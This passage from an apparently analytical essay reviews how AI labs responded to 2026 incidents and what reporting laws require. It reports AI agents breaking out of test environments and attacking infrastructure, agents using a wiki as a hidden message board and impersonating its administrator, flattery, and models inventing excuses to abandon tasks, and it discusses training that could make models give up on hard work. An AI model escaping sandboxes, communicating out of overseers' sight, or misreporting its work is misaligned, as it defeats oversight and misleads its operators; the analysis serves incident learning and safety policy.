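After its July incidents, Anthropic could have had its partner close the internet connection and check it before every test. It did more, and acknowledges that some of its measures "go further than what these incidents might strictly demand". It added them because it wants Claude to behave well when other safeguards fail.

The other incidents that summer support this. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open by mistake, the UK institute had provided one on purpose, and OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier. Fixing the mistake in the first case would not have prevented the other two. But in all three, some models were working on tasks that they couldn't finish, or that looked impossible, within the limits. That suggests a response to the whole class of incidents. One easy part of it is to check that tasks are solvable, and Anthropic now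 asks outside testers to confirm this for each challenge before they run it.

OpenAI says future incidents may not resemble this one, so it is training its models against broader versions of what went wrong. It is using new environments to train them to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

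One event belongs to many classes. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of agents working together, agents with impossible tasks, agents with large reasoning budgets, and tests that relied on shared software. A lab that acted on all four would change much behavior that had caused no trouble. Before acting on a class, staff can check whether it predicts anything new. Anthropic did this for impossible tasks by testing models on ordinary software and data work, and found that several also tried to break out there.

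Training against a class of failures can also overcorrect. A model that learns to stop at impossible tasks may also give up on hard ones. Suppose 30% of training tasks are impossible, and a model earns one point for solving a task or for correctly stopping, and nothing otherwise. If it can't tell which tasks are impossible, stopping earns 0.3 points on average, while trying earns 0.7 times its chance of solving a solvable task. Giving up scores better whenever that chance is below about 43%. If a correct stop earns only 0.1 points, that threshold falls to about 4%, but the model again has more incentive to cheat on impossible tasks.

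Models already invent excuses for giving up. Among the training episodes in which a classifier flagged Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved such an excuse. In the example Anthropic published, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible. If a fix teaches a model to stop, the lab should also test the model on hard tasks that resemble the ones where it should stop but have a solution, and count how many it abandons.

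A broad safeguard can also take little work to add. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the company's infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI had left such protections out of the original evaluation. The result comes only from ExploitGym, where the incident happened, so it doesn't show how well the protections would work elsewhere. They might also make a model hold back on permitted hacking, which would lead the lab to underestimate the model's abilities.

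A lab has the strongest case for acting on a whole class of failures when several different incidents share a feature and the measure adds little burden, as with checking that tasks are solvable. When there has been only one incident and the measure is burdensome, the lab should usually fix the specific problem first, then test whether it belongs to a wider class. The exception is a failure so severe that even one repeat would be unacceptable.

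### Outside review of a lab's conclusions

A company has an interest in concluding that it has learned the right lesson. Two weeks after disclosing its first three break-ins, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent.

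In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The lesson from a low risk rating depends on what keeps the risk low. If it is the safeguards, a lab can expect them to keep a more capable model similarly safe. But if the current model's limited ability keeps the risk low, the next model may be dangerous even with every safeguard still in place. A lab that credited its safeguards in that case would have learned the wrong lesson, and its safety record would look excellent until its models became more capable.

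The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the company's records. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't be sure the published ones are typical.

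About two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much more access for this assessment but could publish much less of what it found. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

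METR also used this access to review another part of the August risk report, on the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disagreement like this is useful to a lab because early warnings should prompt action while the overall risk is still low.

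Outside reviewers also lack an agreed way to measure what they are reviewing. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. For now, reviewers can more easily establish what happened and whether a lab did what it promised than whether its models have become safer.

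### What the law requires a lab to report

Legal deadlines affect how long a lab can think before committing to an explanation. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. In the report, the developer must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but doesn't have to identify a cause and may amend the report later.

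The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI separates the stages more clearly. It calls for an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This schedule fits what happened in 2026, when Anthropic published a firm explanation of its break-ins within days and withdrew it six weeks later.

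Anthropic's first explanation also reached lawmakers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled it better. When an explanation turns out to be wrong, a lab can correct its own plans more easily than a law drafted on the basis of that explanation.

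Reporting duties also leave out many events that a lab could learn from. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the one for deceptive models is narrow too. The agents' message board at OpenAI had harmed nobody by May 2026 and might well not have qualified. Officials who see only legally required reports would be like an airline that studied accidents and ignored near misses.

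Other labs lose a chance to learn when a company keeps an event to itself. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and in May one of them impersonated its administrator. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), the episode became public only around the start of September, although OpenAI apparently knew of it many months before. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for its own break-ins, so an earlier disclosure about the wiki might have started that search sooner.

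### What the labs reported doing

In their public accounts of the main incidents, the companies nearly always describe how they contained the failure but seldom describe checking for new false refusals. None reports comparing several training runs that included a fix with several that didn't. "Not reported" in the table means that a company published nothing clear about the step, though it may still have taken it.

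| Incident | Reversible containment | Rival explanations tested | Held-out variants | Harmless look-alikes | Comparison without the fix | Date or condition for ending it | Sampling of what it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (OpenAI, April 2025) | Prompt change, then rollback | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI, July 2025) | Switched Grok off on X | Removed parts of the prompt | Not reported | Not reported | Prompt with and without the lines | Not reported | Not reported |
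| ChatGPT and distress (OpenAI, autumn 2025) | Moved sensitive chats to other models | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported until May 2026 | One older and one newer model | Not reported | Not reported |
| Goblins (OpenAI, 2025–26) | Prompt line in Codex | Compared rewards on the same tasks | Not reported | Not reported | Users can run Codex without the line | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fable 5 jailbreak (Anthropic, June 2026) | Suspended the model under export controls | Tried the same tasks on other models | Not reported | More false flags, no figure | Outside test of old and new safeguards | Not reported | Keeps most traffic for 30 days |
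| Claude's break-ins (Anthropic, July 2026) | Paused hacking tests | Reran transcripts with changes | New simulated scenarios | Not reported | One training run each way | Conditions for ending pauses | Not reported |
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, July 2026) | Halted research runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | With and without ChatGPT's usual protections | Conditions for ending pauses | Not reported |
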